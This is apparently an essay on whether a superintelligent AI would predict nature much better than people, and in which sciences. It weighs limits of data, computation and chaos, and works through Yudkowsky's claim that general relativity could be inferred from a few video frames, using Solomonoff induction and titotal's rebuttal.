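# Would a superintelligent AI model nature much better than people can, and in which sciences?

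## The question and the terms used to answer it

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It may predict nature far better than human scientists do in some sciences but not in others. People who write about such systems, whether hopeful or fearful, often take this advantage for granted and assume it would lead to medicines, materials or machines that nobody today could design. But a superintelligence still obeys the laws of physics, runs on a finite amount of hardware and learns about the world through instruments. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as having as much computing power and memory as one likes, provided it obeys physical law, so any limit on its abilities also limits every lesser AI.

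A short argument from 2013 contains much of the dispute. That June, leplen, a physics doctoral student who modelled new materials on computers, asked on the forum LessWrong how probable molecular nanotechnology was. This is machinery that builds objects by placing atoms exactly where the designer wants them, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s. Writers on AI risk often named it as something a superintelligence would invent. In an earlier post, *For FAI* ("FAI" means "friendly AI"), leplen had complained about this habit and doubted that people lacked such machines only because they were "just not smart enough".

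One of leplen's objections was that modelling is hard. Nobody can exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, which governs electrons, for most molecules, so physicists use approximations and learn by experiment which ones to trust. A commenter answered that this obstacle is unlike the others. The laws of physics are the same for every engineer, but the difficulty of modelling something depends largely on who is modelling it, so a superintelligence could expect a major advantage here. Another commenter replied that the same could be said of any phenomenon. Intelligence helps with modelling, but to show that an AI would have a large advantage in this field in particular, one has to identify plausible approaches that an AI could use and people could not.

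The demand is fair, since "it would be cleverer" is equally true in every science and so doesn't help us identify where the cleverness would be useful. It is also hard to meet, because a person cannot easily describe a method that only a better mind would think of. But a person can look at whatever stops progress in a field now and ask whether cleverness could remove it.

The second commenter also guessed that the advantage would be larger in social science. Testing a hypothesis there requires making sense of huge datasets, interpreting complicated statistical relationships correctly and fitting the result to everything else one knows, which evolution never prepared people to do. Evolution did give people a feel for each other's motives, which an AI might take a long while to match, but that feel can mislead them when the right hypothesis is counter-intuitive. The commenter doubted that an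 AI would find any great aid to thought in physics that people with computers couldn't exploit equally well. This reasoning led to a rule of thumb called the reliability heuristic, which is that the more reliable a field's predictions already are, the smaller an AI's relative advantage in it. If a field keeps predicting correctly, then either human faculties suit it or software makes up for what they lack, so there is less to improve. An AI would also gain from thinking faster and coordinating many copies of itself, but these would help it in every science, so they give no reason to single one out.

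One participant disagreed, and thought an AI would find molecules easier to experiment on than people. Children get years of low-stakes practice at dealing with others, and an AI that had to learn negotiation from live people might also need years. The reply was that the internet already holds an enormous record of people dealing with one another and reporting how it went.

### Three jobs called modelling

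The participants disagreed partly because they used "modelling" for three separate jobs. Inferring a law means working out from observations which regularity holds, as Newton did when he concluded from the motions of the planets and the Moon that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Computing consequences means working out what a known law implies for a particular system, as an astronomer does when using Newton's law to predict when a comet will return. Gathering data means making the observations, as the astronomer does when measuring the comet's position with a telescope. A natural law here means any stable regularity in how the world behaves, even one that takes a large computer program to write down.

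leplen's complaint was about computing consequences. Physicists already have the law, and the trouble is the price of applying it to many interacting particles. Social scientists mostly lack the law. The quarrel about practising on people was a quarrel about data. An AI could be far ahead of people at one of these jobs and level with them at another, all within a single science, so "physics" and "social science" may be rather coarse units for the heuristic to work on.

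Where an exact calculation exists, even a slow one, modellers can use it instead of laboratory experiments to check fast approximations. A participant in the 2013 discussion called this a trade-off between data and computation. Another participant cited Drexler's reply to the objection that modelling is hard, which was that engineers need to model only some useful systems and can design them with enough tolerance to absorb the model's errors. Weather forecasters don't have this freedom because they must model the atmosphere as it is.

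The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the limiting case in 1814, an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough to analyse all this information. For this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace assumed that this intellect already had the laws and the data, and he put no limit on its computing. A superintelligence may be superb at inferring laws, but it would have limited computing and would have to wait for measurements. Heninger and Johnson add that in systems like the weather, where small errors grow exponentially, very slightly inaccurate measurements would make predictions fail even if the modeller knew the laws exactly.

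Laplace thought that astronomy offered a "feeble idea" of the intellect he imagined, and that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. A superintelligence would fall somewhere between the human mind and that intellect, and there is no reason to expect it to be equally close to that intellect in every science.

### Ceilings and headroom

Relative advantage means how much better the AI does than people equipped with ordinary computers and specialised software. Comparing it with unaided people would be uninformative, since even a pocket calculator beats them at arithmetic. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), a critique of arguments that AI threatens human survival, compares AI with people who also have state-of-the-art AI tools. For example, an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but might have been hardly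 any faster than one in late 2022 who used image generators. That comparison suits questions about who will hold power, but not a question about modelling, because people who have a superintelligence as their tool can by definition do whatever it does. Even the definition used here is imprecise, because some specialised scientific software is itself AI.

The ceiling of a task is the best performance any modeller could reach, given the obtainable data and the laws of physics. Headroom is the gap between the ceiling and what people with their computers achieve now. If people score H, the AI scores A and the ceiling is C, then the AI's advantage, A − H, cannot exceed the headroom, C − H, because A cannot exceed C. A large advantage therefore requires a lot of headroom and an AI that can close much of that gap.

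Headroom can be small because a task is easy. Nobody, however intelligent, will beat a careful adult at tic-tac-toe. It can also be small because a task is so hard that nobody can do it well, in which case, as Heninger and Johnson put it, the ceiling is low. AI Impacts adds tasks in which people already get most of the possible value, such as designing table forks, which are perhaps 95% as good as they can be. According to the same essay, one sign of ample headroom is that people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, one could have guessed that machines would outdo people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads and nothing about arithmetic requires that limit. People who think about macroeconomics with intuitions borrowed from the behaviour of water may be similarly limited. The 2013 commenter bet on social science for much the same reason.

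The reliability heuristic is incomplete because it uses only H. Poor predictions may mean that people are bad at a field in which something smarter would do well, or that the ceiling is low and people are already near it. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) raise the same question about forecasts of success, such as which film or message will become popular. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, they ask whether success is more like the return of a comet or the roll of a die.

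They define the question precisely with a small model. Let an outcome be s = f(q) + ε, where q ("skill") stands for every stable quality of the thing that might succeed, and ε ("luck") is random noise. Let F be the share of the variation in outcomes that remains among things of equal skill. The best possible forecaster, who knows q and f perfectly, then explains at most a share R² = 1 − F of the variation. F is close to zero when skill decides nearly everything. When luck does, as in roulette, F is close to one and even this forecaster can explain almost none of the variation.

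Martin and colleagues then tested how predictable one social system is by forecasting how far messages would spread on Twitter. They had unusually rich data, including how well the same content had done before, but their best model explained less than half of the variation. In simulations on a similar network, a forecaster with perfect advance knowledge could explain much more, but the attainable share fell sharply when estimates of a message's quality were slightly wrong or when messages varied more in quality. They concluded that, realistically, forecasts could not do much better than theirs.

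Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, deny that anyone can know such a thing about an open, changing system. They split the error of a forecast into four parts:

error = poorly measured inputs + poorly measured outcome + wrong model + chance

Perfect knowledge would eliminate all of the prediction error except the last part, chance. A researcher sees only the total error and cannot tell how much of it is chance. Statisticians use "irreducible error" to mean the error left for any modeller who has only the given data, and it can shrink when somebody collects new data. A claim that something is unpredictable therefore needs to specify what information the prediction would be based on. Predictability also depends on the question. For example, whether a person will have a child is easier to predict than when.

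In this decomposition, extra intelligence would help directly by correcting the wrong model. It could also improve the inputs, because a clever researcher may build a better variable from existing records. It could do little about a fact that nobody recorded, except arrange for someone to collect it.

Yan and Rahal are right that a disappointing score never proves that the ceiling is near. But researchers can prove a ceiling for some chaotic systems, and for something like Twitter they can estimate one by simulation, though the estimate is only as good as the simulated network. The heuristic might still be right in most fields. That depends on where the ceilings are, which can't be determined from how reliable present predictions are.

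### What runs short when intelligence does not

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, gives examples of three limits on human ability. Chess illustrates a computational limit, because more computation means better play. Writing illustrates an intrinsic limit, and medical research a limit of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that most tasks aren't like chess. If so, a useful question about any science is what would still limit it once it had as much intelligence as it could use.

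Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up that question in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one ingredient while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He suggests that people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. In the standard formula for ingredients that strongly complement each other, output levels off at a limit set by the scarce ingredient, however fast the plentiful one grows.

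Amodei lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world, since processes in cells and animals take time and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between the many theories. Third, some systems are so intrinsically complex that even a very powerful AI could predict them only marginally further ahead than today's computers can. Fourth, people impose constraints through the rules for clinical trials, the behaviour of governments and an unwillingness to change habits. Fifth, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

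Most of these limits affect gathering data or computing consequences. They affect inferring a law from existing data less, though a sufficiently tangled system can prevent that too. Intelligence alone would therefore probably help first with inferring laws.

The list does not show how much each factor limits progress, and people who accept something like it still disagree about particular fields. AI Impacts gives medicine as an example of a field where thinking is not the main bottleneck. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, expects high returns to intelligence in biology, partly because a limit that is hard in the short run may soften later. An intelligent agent can devise a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Some of his readers thought that even he overstated the bottlenecks, and asked how he could be confident that a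 much smarter AI would find no way around them. This disagreement can't be settled in general terms, because a way around one limit may not work for another.

Most sciences face several limits at once. The most informative cases are those in which one limit matters far more than the rest, and each of the eight cases below isolates a different one. Five of these limits are the small number of observations when recovering gravity from a few frames of video, the amount of computation needed to calculate the electrons in a molecule, chaos in weather forecasting, the wait for experiments in cell biology, and voters' reactions to published election forecasts.

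## What a more capable modeller could do that people with computers cannot

The 2013 commenter wanted plausible approaches to a field that an AI could use and people could not. Writers on superintelligence have suggested that an AI could think faster, run many copies of itself that work together, grasp whole literatures, hold more in working memory, recognise patterns better and form concepts that no human would. Software already gives people some of these abilities. The commenter set speed and copies aside because they would help in every science, but they would help some sciences more than others.

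### Speed, copies and reading

Faster thought shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share t of the time, infinitely fast thought would make the project at most 1/(1 − t) times as fast. A mathematician who spends 99% of a project thinking could finish it up to 100 times as fast, while a biologist who spends half of it waiting for cells to grow could finish at most twice as fast. Computers already let people calculate very quickly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate and how to interpret the answer. Speed also affects when a discovery is made more than what can eventually be discovered, since a slower thinker with the same abilities would make the same discovery later. Forecasts are an exception, because a forecast is useful only if it is finished before the event.

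Running many copies of an AI also helps more in some fields than in others. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, points out that the supply of human minds depends on birth rates, whereas anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more AI agents in them. His post *Superintelligence is already here, today* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that mathematicians usually work in small groups on a hard problem for months, but an AI can take twenty techniques and try them all on a thousand problems. This suits fields with many separate problems and answers that are quick to check. Copies add less when progress depends on one difficult idea. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world team" of thousands of people who voted on their moves. Copies of a single mind would also share its blind spots.

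An AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes. Smith thinks this removes much of the "burden of knowledge", the growing time a scientist needs to catch up with even one subject. A theoretical physicist who replied to him described asking a language model whether a concept existed in other disciplines and learning that several had it under different names. Such links can be valuable. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample would produce a strange kind of elliptic curve, which connected two distant parts of mathematics. Much of AI's early help with the problems Paul Erdős left behind consisted of finding relevant results already in print.

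People can find the same papers with a search engine, but only if they know which words to search for, so ordinary software provides only part of this advantage. The advantage should matter most in fields with large, scattered literatures.

### Expertise as simulation and pattern recognition

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (*Physica Scripta*, 2017) approaches the problem through research on human experts. In his account, an expert has a large store of patterns for recognising situations and can combine them into a mental simulation of what will happen next.

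One of the psychologist Gary Klein's cases illustrates both pattern matching and simulation. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire, with little effect. The room was too hot for a small fire, but too quiet for such a hot one. He ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Sotala's explanation is that the lieutenant had automatically compared the scene with his stored pattern of a kitchen fire and felt the mismatch. With more time, he might also have run a simulation and worked out that a fire underneath would explain what he had noticed.

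Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, sets the limit. A professor who used only three factors, inflation, unemployment and the foreign exchange rate, still predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less capable experts could name only two factors and built no simulation. The professor's main error was to believe what the government said about how ruthlessly it would close unproductive plants.

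People can already build computer models with tens of thousands of variables, but they find it harder to combine many different kinds of knowledge in one model. Sotala describes a skilled forecaster who considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production. The forecaster weighed the country's financial reserves, its need for social spending and its rulers' doubts about controlling the price, then concluded that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". An AI with more working memory might write out how such factors affect one another, and correct the model when a prediction failed. Adding memory chips wouldn't be enough, because working memory seems to depend partly on telling relevant information from irrelevant. The ability to model many different factors together would be most useful for things like economies and cells, which have many interacting causes, and would add little to a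 model of a falling stone.

Pattern recognition also works better in some fields than in others. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman say that a domain has high "validity" if identifiable cues have stable relationships with what happens afterwards. Sotala adds that validity depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory that made their measurements informative. Similarly, a statistical program found that men who "like" a Facebook page about being confused after naps are more likely to be heterosexual, a cue that no human expert would have guessed. But people ran that program, so people with specialised software already have much of this advantage. A superintelligence would have to improve on it, perhaps by thinking of better things to look for or by learning from fewer examples.

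Sotala also reports a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Astronomers, physicists, chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stock brokers perform badly. Shanteau's explanation is that weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out. An AI that never found out would have trouble improving too, so the comparison gives only limited support to the reliability heuristic, which predicts a larger advantage for AI where human predictions are poor.

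Sotala argues that a learner can get feedback from records, which is a good argument wherever somebody recorded the outcome. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in grandmasters' published games than playing live opponents, and an AI could likewise test its models of people against online records. Sotala expects that an AI could master mathematics and software security with little outside contact but would probably need new experiments in physics.

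### Do limits to prediction leave people near them?

Sotala was replying to people who think the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. The 2016 preprint of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes one of them at length, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates as one predicts further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but denies that their existence shows that people are anywhere near them.

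The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of signals between neurons all limit human intelligence. These limits have nothing to do with how much a mind could gain by being smarter, so it would be an odd coincidence if the gains stopped at the human level. Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people. Within the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter, and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 3.8%, so extra ability seems to keep helping throughout the human range.

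This career evidence is weak support for a claim about prediction, since a slight edge may be enough to win a competitive place. Sotala's evidence from forecasting tournaments is more relevant. Tournament organisers grade forecasts with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and random guessing on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. In the first year of a large tournament, the best participants, called "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors. Most forecasters therefore had plenty of room to improve.

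But the superforecasters scored 0.07 in the second year. No mind can score below 0, so on those questions a superintelligence could have improved on the best people by at most 0.07. On harder questions the gap could be larger or smaller, so we can't infer from Sotala's argument how far people are from the limit in any particular science. Sotala also became more cautious between versions. The preprint's abstract suggested that AI might master domains now too hard for humans, and that limits to prediction hardly constrain it in practice. The later abstract says only that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence".

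### Two arguments for small headroom

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that would let us compare machines with each other and with people. According to *The Difference Between Knowing More and Being Smarter*, he measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience and prior information, rather than how well it performs. In a series of posts in March 2026, he concluded that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum. He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, and said that at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

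On this view, a learner who has extracted all the information in a body of data can't do better by being cleverer. Chollet grants that even smart people fall somewhat short of the optimum, and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall. But he says people can mostly get these things from external tools. Smith had also raised the possibility that people are already close to the theoretical maximum at finding patterns in sparse data. He says Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart normal person when choosing a restaurant.

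An optimum surely exists, since the word just means the ceiling, but Chollet's critics can still ask how close people are to it. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that we shouldn't think of intelligence as a single quantity like height but calls the rest of the claim mostly wrong. People could also be near the optimum in some tasks and far from it in others. Prior knowledge is an input to Chollet's ratio, and evolution gave people useful expectations about solid objects and other people, but none about how thousands of genes interact.

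Small error rates can also matter a great deal in a long argument. Suppose that someone gets each step right 99% of the time, that errors are independent and that nobody checks the work. After about ten steps, the chance of at least one mistake reaches 10%. Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time can go about 105 steps before reaching the same risk. People reduce this difference by checking each other's work and using proof-checking software, so a more accurate modeller's advantage should be largest in subjects where checking is difficult.

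Smith disputes the claim that tools such as notebooks and databases fully make up for people's small working memory. A library stores far more than a brain can, but before a group can use a complicated pattern, somebody has to notice it and explain it to the others. Smith argues that an AI can work with the whole pattern at once, without breaking it into pieces small enough to explain.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has a more radical view and expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. In the interview *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program given enough time and memory. He argued that people can increase both with technology. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

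Some ideas might still be impossible for a human mind to grasp, however fast it became. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond people in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch rejects this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the problem is speed or memory, he writes, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the problem is something else, Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other mind can.

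In the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant objected that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which neither people nor AIs have, and that limited memory in effect limits which theories one can entertain. Another argued that a small child who knows basic arithmetic could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so carry out any computation step by step, without understanding what it was for. Deutsch also distinguishes understanding from computation, but this means that the universality of computers can't by itself show that human understanding is universal, or rule out explanations that only a larger mind could follow.

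Patel objected that speed and memory may not be so easy to expand, and asked whether a person who can barely read could develop the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought that such a person could, barring brain damage, after learning enough of the surrounding culture. His claim is about what people could eventually do, whereas relative advantage concerns people with ordinary computers. If he is right, there are no concepts that people could never understand, but an AI could still be centuries ahead of them.

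### Laws too complex to hold in mind

Human science depends on compression, Smith writes in his introduction to Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, a discussion with Anthropic's AI model. Scientists reduce a phenomenon such as the conservation of momentum to a formula that one person can teach another. But he thinks nature may also contain stable, useful patterns that are too complicated for anyone to hold in mind or even notice, which he calls "cloud laws" in a later essay.

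Smith's example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles by which people convey meaning in words, and made little progress. Language models then learned to write fluently, although nobody could write down the rules they used. He suspects that there are similar patterns in materials science and biology, and perhaps in economics and the study of turbulence. An AI could exploit these patterns, but probably couldn't explain them to people.

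Language shows that people can use a regularity that has no short description, since children learn to speak even though people can't state the rules. But because children can learn it, language doesn't show that a regularity can be too complex for a human mind. The relation between a protein's chemical sequence and its shape is a better example, because no human can use it unaided, while the AI program AlphaFold can predict the shape from the sequence.

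Whether anyone "knows" such a law depends on whether knowing it requires being able to state it. If being able to use it is enough, then people already know many regularities that they can't state. The fire lieutenant knew something about fires that he couldn't put into words, at least at first. Smith says that nobody at the German company Zeiss can fully explain how it makes such smooth mirrors, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. A short law offers more, because someone who understands why gravity weakens with distance as it does can apply the rule to a planet that nobody has visited, and has some idea of when it might fail. A pattern learned from a million examples may fail without warning on an example unlike them. A superintelligence might understand the pattern well enough to predict the failure, but its human users would have to trust the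 prediction.

People could still test a superintelligent AI's model, most simply by comparing its predictions with cases it has never seen. If it gets 300 cases in a row right, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, provided that the cases are independent and future ones are of the same kind. Such tests are easy to run for molecules and daily weather, but nearly impossible for wars, because there are too few of them and each is different. Mathematics allows a stricter check, since a computer can verify a proof that no person has followed in full.

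A reader of Noahpinion doubted that people need cloud laws to control things. Engineers rarely apply the underlying physics directly to run a machine. They use simple controllers that measure how far the machine has drifted from its target and correct it, and AI has so far added only marginal benefits to this kind of control in cases like fusion reactors. Such controllers work when a process can be corrected while it is running, but they are less help to someone who must choose one drug to test out of a million or who gets only one attempt.

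An AI would also need a lot of data to find such laws. A few observations may be enough to identify a short rule, but many complicated rules will fit the same few observations equally well. Language models had trillions of words to learn from. Materials science and biology are therefore good candidates, because researchers can repeat experiments in large numbers and atoms behave the same way each time. In turbulence, an AI might find regularities in the average flow even if chaos kept it from predicting the path of each eddy. Economics looks less promising, since there are few comparable recessions and people may change their behaviour once others learn to predict it.

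Smith expects sparse data to limit AI as well as people. Sparse data are less of a handicap when the law being sought can be stated briefly, and the interesting question in those cases is how few observations a more capable modeller would need to find it.

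## Inferring gravity from a few frames of video

The laws of gravity are short, so gravity is a good test of how few observations a very capable modeller would need. In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later founded LessWrong, claimed in a short story, *That Alien Message*, that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. "Bayesian" means that it uses the rules of probability theory to revise the probability of every hypothesis whenever it observes something. General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might still prefer Isaac Newton's older theory, in which masses attract each other, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". If the first frame showed a bent blade of grass, the AI might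 guess Einstein's theory from that alone.

In the story, aliens make stars flicker to send Earth pictures, one bit per second. The people in the story are much cleverer than real people. The first picture, about four million bits, takes a month and a half to arrive, and they have ten years to study it before the next one starts. They work out that it is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second picture shows small movements, and the third gives information about accelerations. By the fifth, the picture is almost exactly what they expect. To avoid fooling themselves with theories that only fit known data, they show bright students the first 32 rows of a picture and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

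Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein didn't come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. An AI that thought fast enough could study each frame of a video as thoroughly as the civilisation in the story studied each picture. But the theory these people build from the pictures still has gaps when they get access to the aliens' internet, where they read a few physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments.

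### Listing a theory and believing it

The claim can be read weakly, to mean that the AI puts general relativity on a list of theories worth testing, or strongly, to mean that it gives the theory a high enough probability to affect what it expects to see.

Yudkowsky's other writing supports the weak reading. *Changing the Definition of Science*, his essay on the site Read the Sequences, sketches how the AI might reason. It notices that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises Newton's laws. Because Newton's gravity acts across empty space, the AI looks for theories in which influences travel from place to place, tries out a universal speed limit, and considers that general relativity "might be worth testing". A wiki summary, which LessWrong printed when it reran *That Alien Message*, makes a more modest claim still, that one or two frames could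 yield principles like "Galilean gravity", the rule that falling objects accelerate steadily.

The weak reading is unimpressive if the reasoner has unlimited computing power, because it could list every possible theory before seeing any frames. A physically possible AI can't do that, and would need real mathematical imagination to think of general relativity. Yudkowsky points out that people have shown such imagination, since Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. The weak reading is therefore plausible. To judge the strong one, we need a way to measure how much evidence the frames contain.

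### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for the most anyone could learn from data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s as a method for predicting any sequence. Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue *Solomonoff induction* explains it at length.

The method starts by writing all observations as a string of bits. A frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with 32 bits for the colour of each pixel, is about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. Every computer program that reads the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one counts as a hypothesis. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. This is an exact version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. After each new bit, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit. A program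 that gave it zero probability is eliminated, and one that gave it a low probability loses most of its weight. To predict the next bit, the method takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

If a program gave the whole body of data a probability P, its weight is now 2^(−L) × P. We can express this as a cost in bits:

cost = L + log₂(1/P)

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program, which is small if the program predicted the data well. The program with the smallest total has the most weight, and each additional bit halves a program's weight.

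One of Arbital's examples compares a very short program, which always gives the next bit a 99% chance of being a 1, with a program 200 bits longer that estimates the frequency of 1s from the bits so far. Suppose that half the bits are 1s. Each 1 roughly doubles the short program's relative weight, but each 0 divides it by about 50. That weight therefore falls by a factor of about 25 every two bits, and the longer program outweighs the short one after fewer than 100 bits.

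If one law of physics takes 1,000 more bits to write down than another, it starts at a disadvantage of a factor of 2^1000, which is about a 1 followed by 301 zeros. To make that up, it must save 1,000 bits in describing the data, which it could do by giving each of 1,000 observations twice the probability that the shorter law gives it. Ten more such observations would put it ahead by about a thousand to one. If the two laws make the same predictions about everything the camera records, the longer one keeps its full disadvantage however long the video runs.

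Mathematicians have proved that if some program correctly describes the source of the data, the method's total expected error, even over infinitely many predictions, stays below a limit proportional to that program's length. This guarantees good predictions, but the method may not find the true law, because a false law that predicts the same observations can keep its weight.

No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, since it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. In the comments on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a later posting of the same dialogue, one reader argued that even a version limited to programs of a useful length would need more computing than the observable universe could supply. The method therefore gives a ceiling for inference. A real superintelligence would fall short of that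 ceiling by an unknown amount and, like Einstein, would have to find good theories by cleverer means than trying them all.

### What relativity adds to a falling apple

If an apple starts to fall at the first frame of a webcam video shot at 60 frames per second, it has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the third frame, a thirtieth of a second later. That is about ten pixels if each pixel covers half a millimetre. The apple's positions in the three frames give one estimate of its acceleration. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration.

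Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the apple's acceleration by a little under one part in a billion. Over 5.4 millimetres, that is about four trillionths of a metre, much less than the width of an atom and more than a hundred million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera wouldn't reveal the correction, because the AI doesn't know the Earth's mass and radius in advance. It has to estimate the acceleration from the video, and that estimate would already include the correction.

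Relativity therefore saves no bits. The frames may make both theories more or less likely compared with others, but they don't change the ratio between the probabilities of Newton's theory and Einstein's. If Einstein's theory takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its probability is negligible. If it takes only five more, the odds against it are 32 to 1, so it was already a serious contender before the video began.

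Nobody has counted the difference, and readers of LessWrong disagree about it. One argued that Newton's theory may seem so much simpler only because of how people learn physics, since Einstein's equations are short for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as flat geometry. They take far longer to solve, but Solomonoff's method scores programs by their length, regardless of running time. A critic replied that Newton's law still takes fewer symbols, and that "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" takes fewer than either and predicts the same video. The critic did concede that general relativity might be the simplest theory for somebody who knew what Einstein knew, including the evidence that light always travels at the same speed, but an AI with three frames wouldn't have that evidence.

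### The case against the strong reading

That critic was titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who published a detailed rebuttal of the strong reading in April 2023. titotal agrees that the mathematics would not be an obstacle and that the first few images would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. For example, two images of an apple that has turned slightly could reveal that it is a solid three-dimensional object. But successive frames are so alike that new ones soon add little information. Once 20 frames have shown steady acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. Similarly, a 400-megapixel camera captures little more information than a cheap one if both have their lens caps on. Yudkowsky had himself written that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version.

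titotal also argues that a video of two falling apples seems to count against Newton. In his theory all masses attract each other, yet the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching. titotal imagined two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, but made mistakes in the arithmetic. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which gives each an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, over ten times titotal's figure. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, where titotal had a tenth of a nanometre. With no other forces acting, they would meet after about 30 hours, where titotal had five days. The corrected numbers don't rescue Yudkowsky's claim, since 1.3 nanometres is still only about 1/400,000 of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times as hard as the other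 apple pulls.

To explain the fall, Newton's theory needs an unseen object outside the picture, about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. titotal says Occam's razor is "not kind" to such an idea. But Solomonoff's method penalises programs for their length, however massive the objects they describe, and a number like 10²⁵ takes only a few bits to write, so the object's mass adds little to the penalty. In a similar example from Arbital, people once used Occam's razor against the idea that certain hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because it implied so many more stars. But a program that describes more stars of a familiar kind is hardly longer, and may be shorter than one that adds a new kind of mist.

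Adding an unseen planet still complicates the explanation, however, and for this video it has no advantage over a bare rule that things accelerate downwards. Other possible explanations are that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, that objects have an invisible property like electric charge that draws them to the ground, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. The last possibility lends some support to the weak reading. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, and an AI might notice the same thing.

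An AI that guessed that masses attract each other would still have to find out how the attraction changes with distance. One of titotal's readers pointed out that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. titotal accepted that this made the law worth considering, but saw no evidence in the frames that gravity varies with distance. Over a metre of height, gravity changes by about one part in three million.

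### Experiments made to separate theories

An AI might try to detect the gravitational pull between apples by averaging over a vast number of videos, so that the effects of the wind cancelled out. titotal replies that the wind's effects may not cancel out. Two apples close together could alter the flow of air so that it pushes them very slightly towards each other, and more videos would then make the measurement more precise without removing that error.

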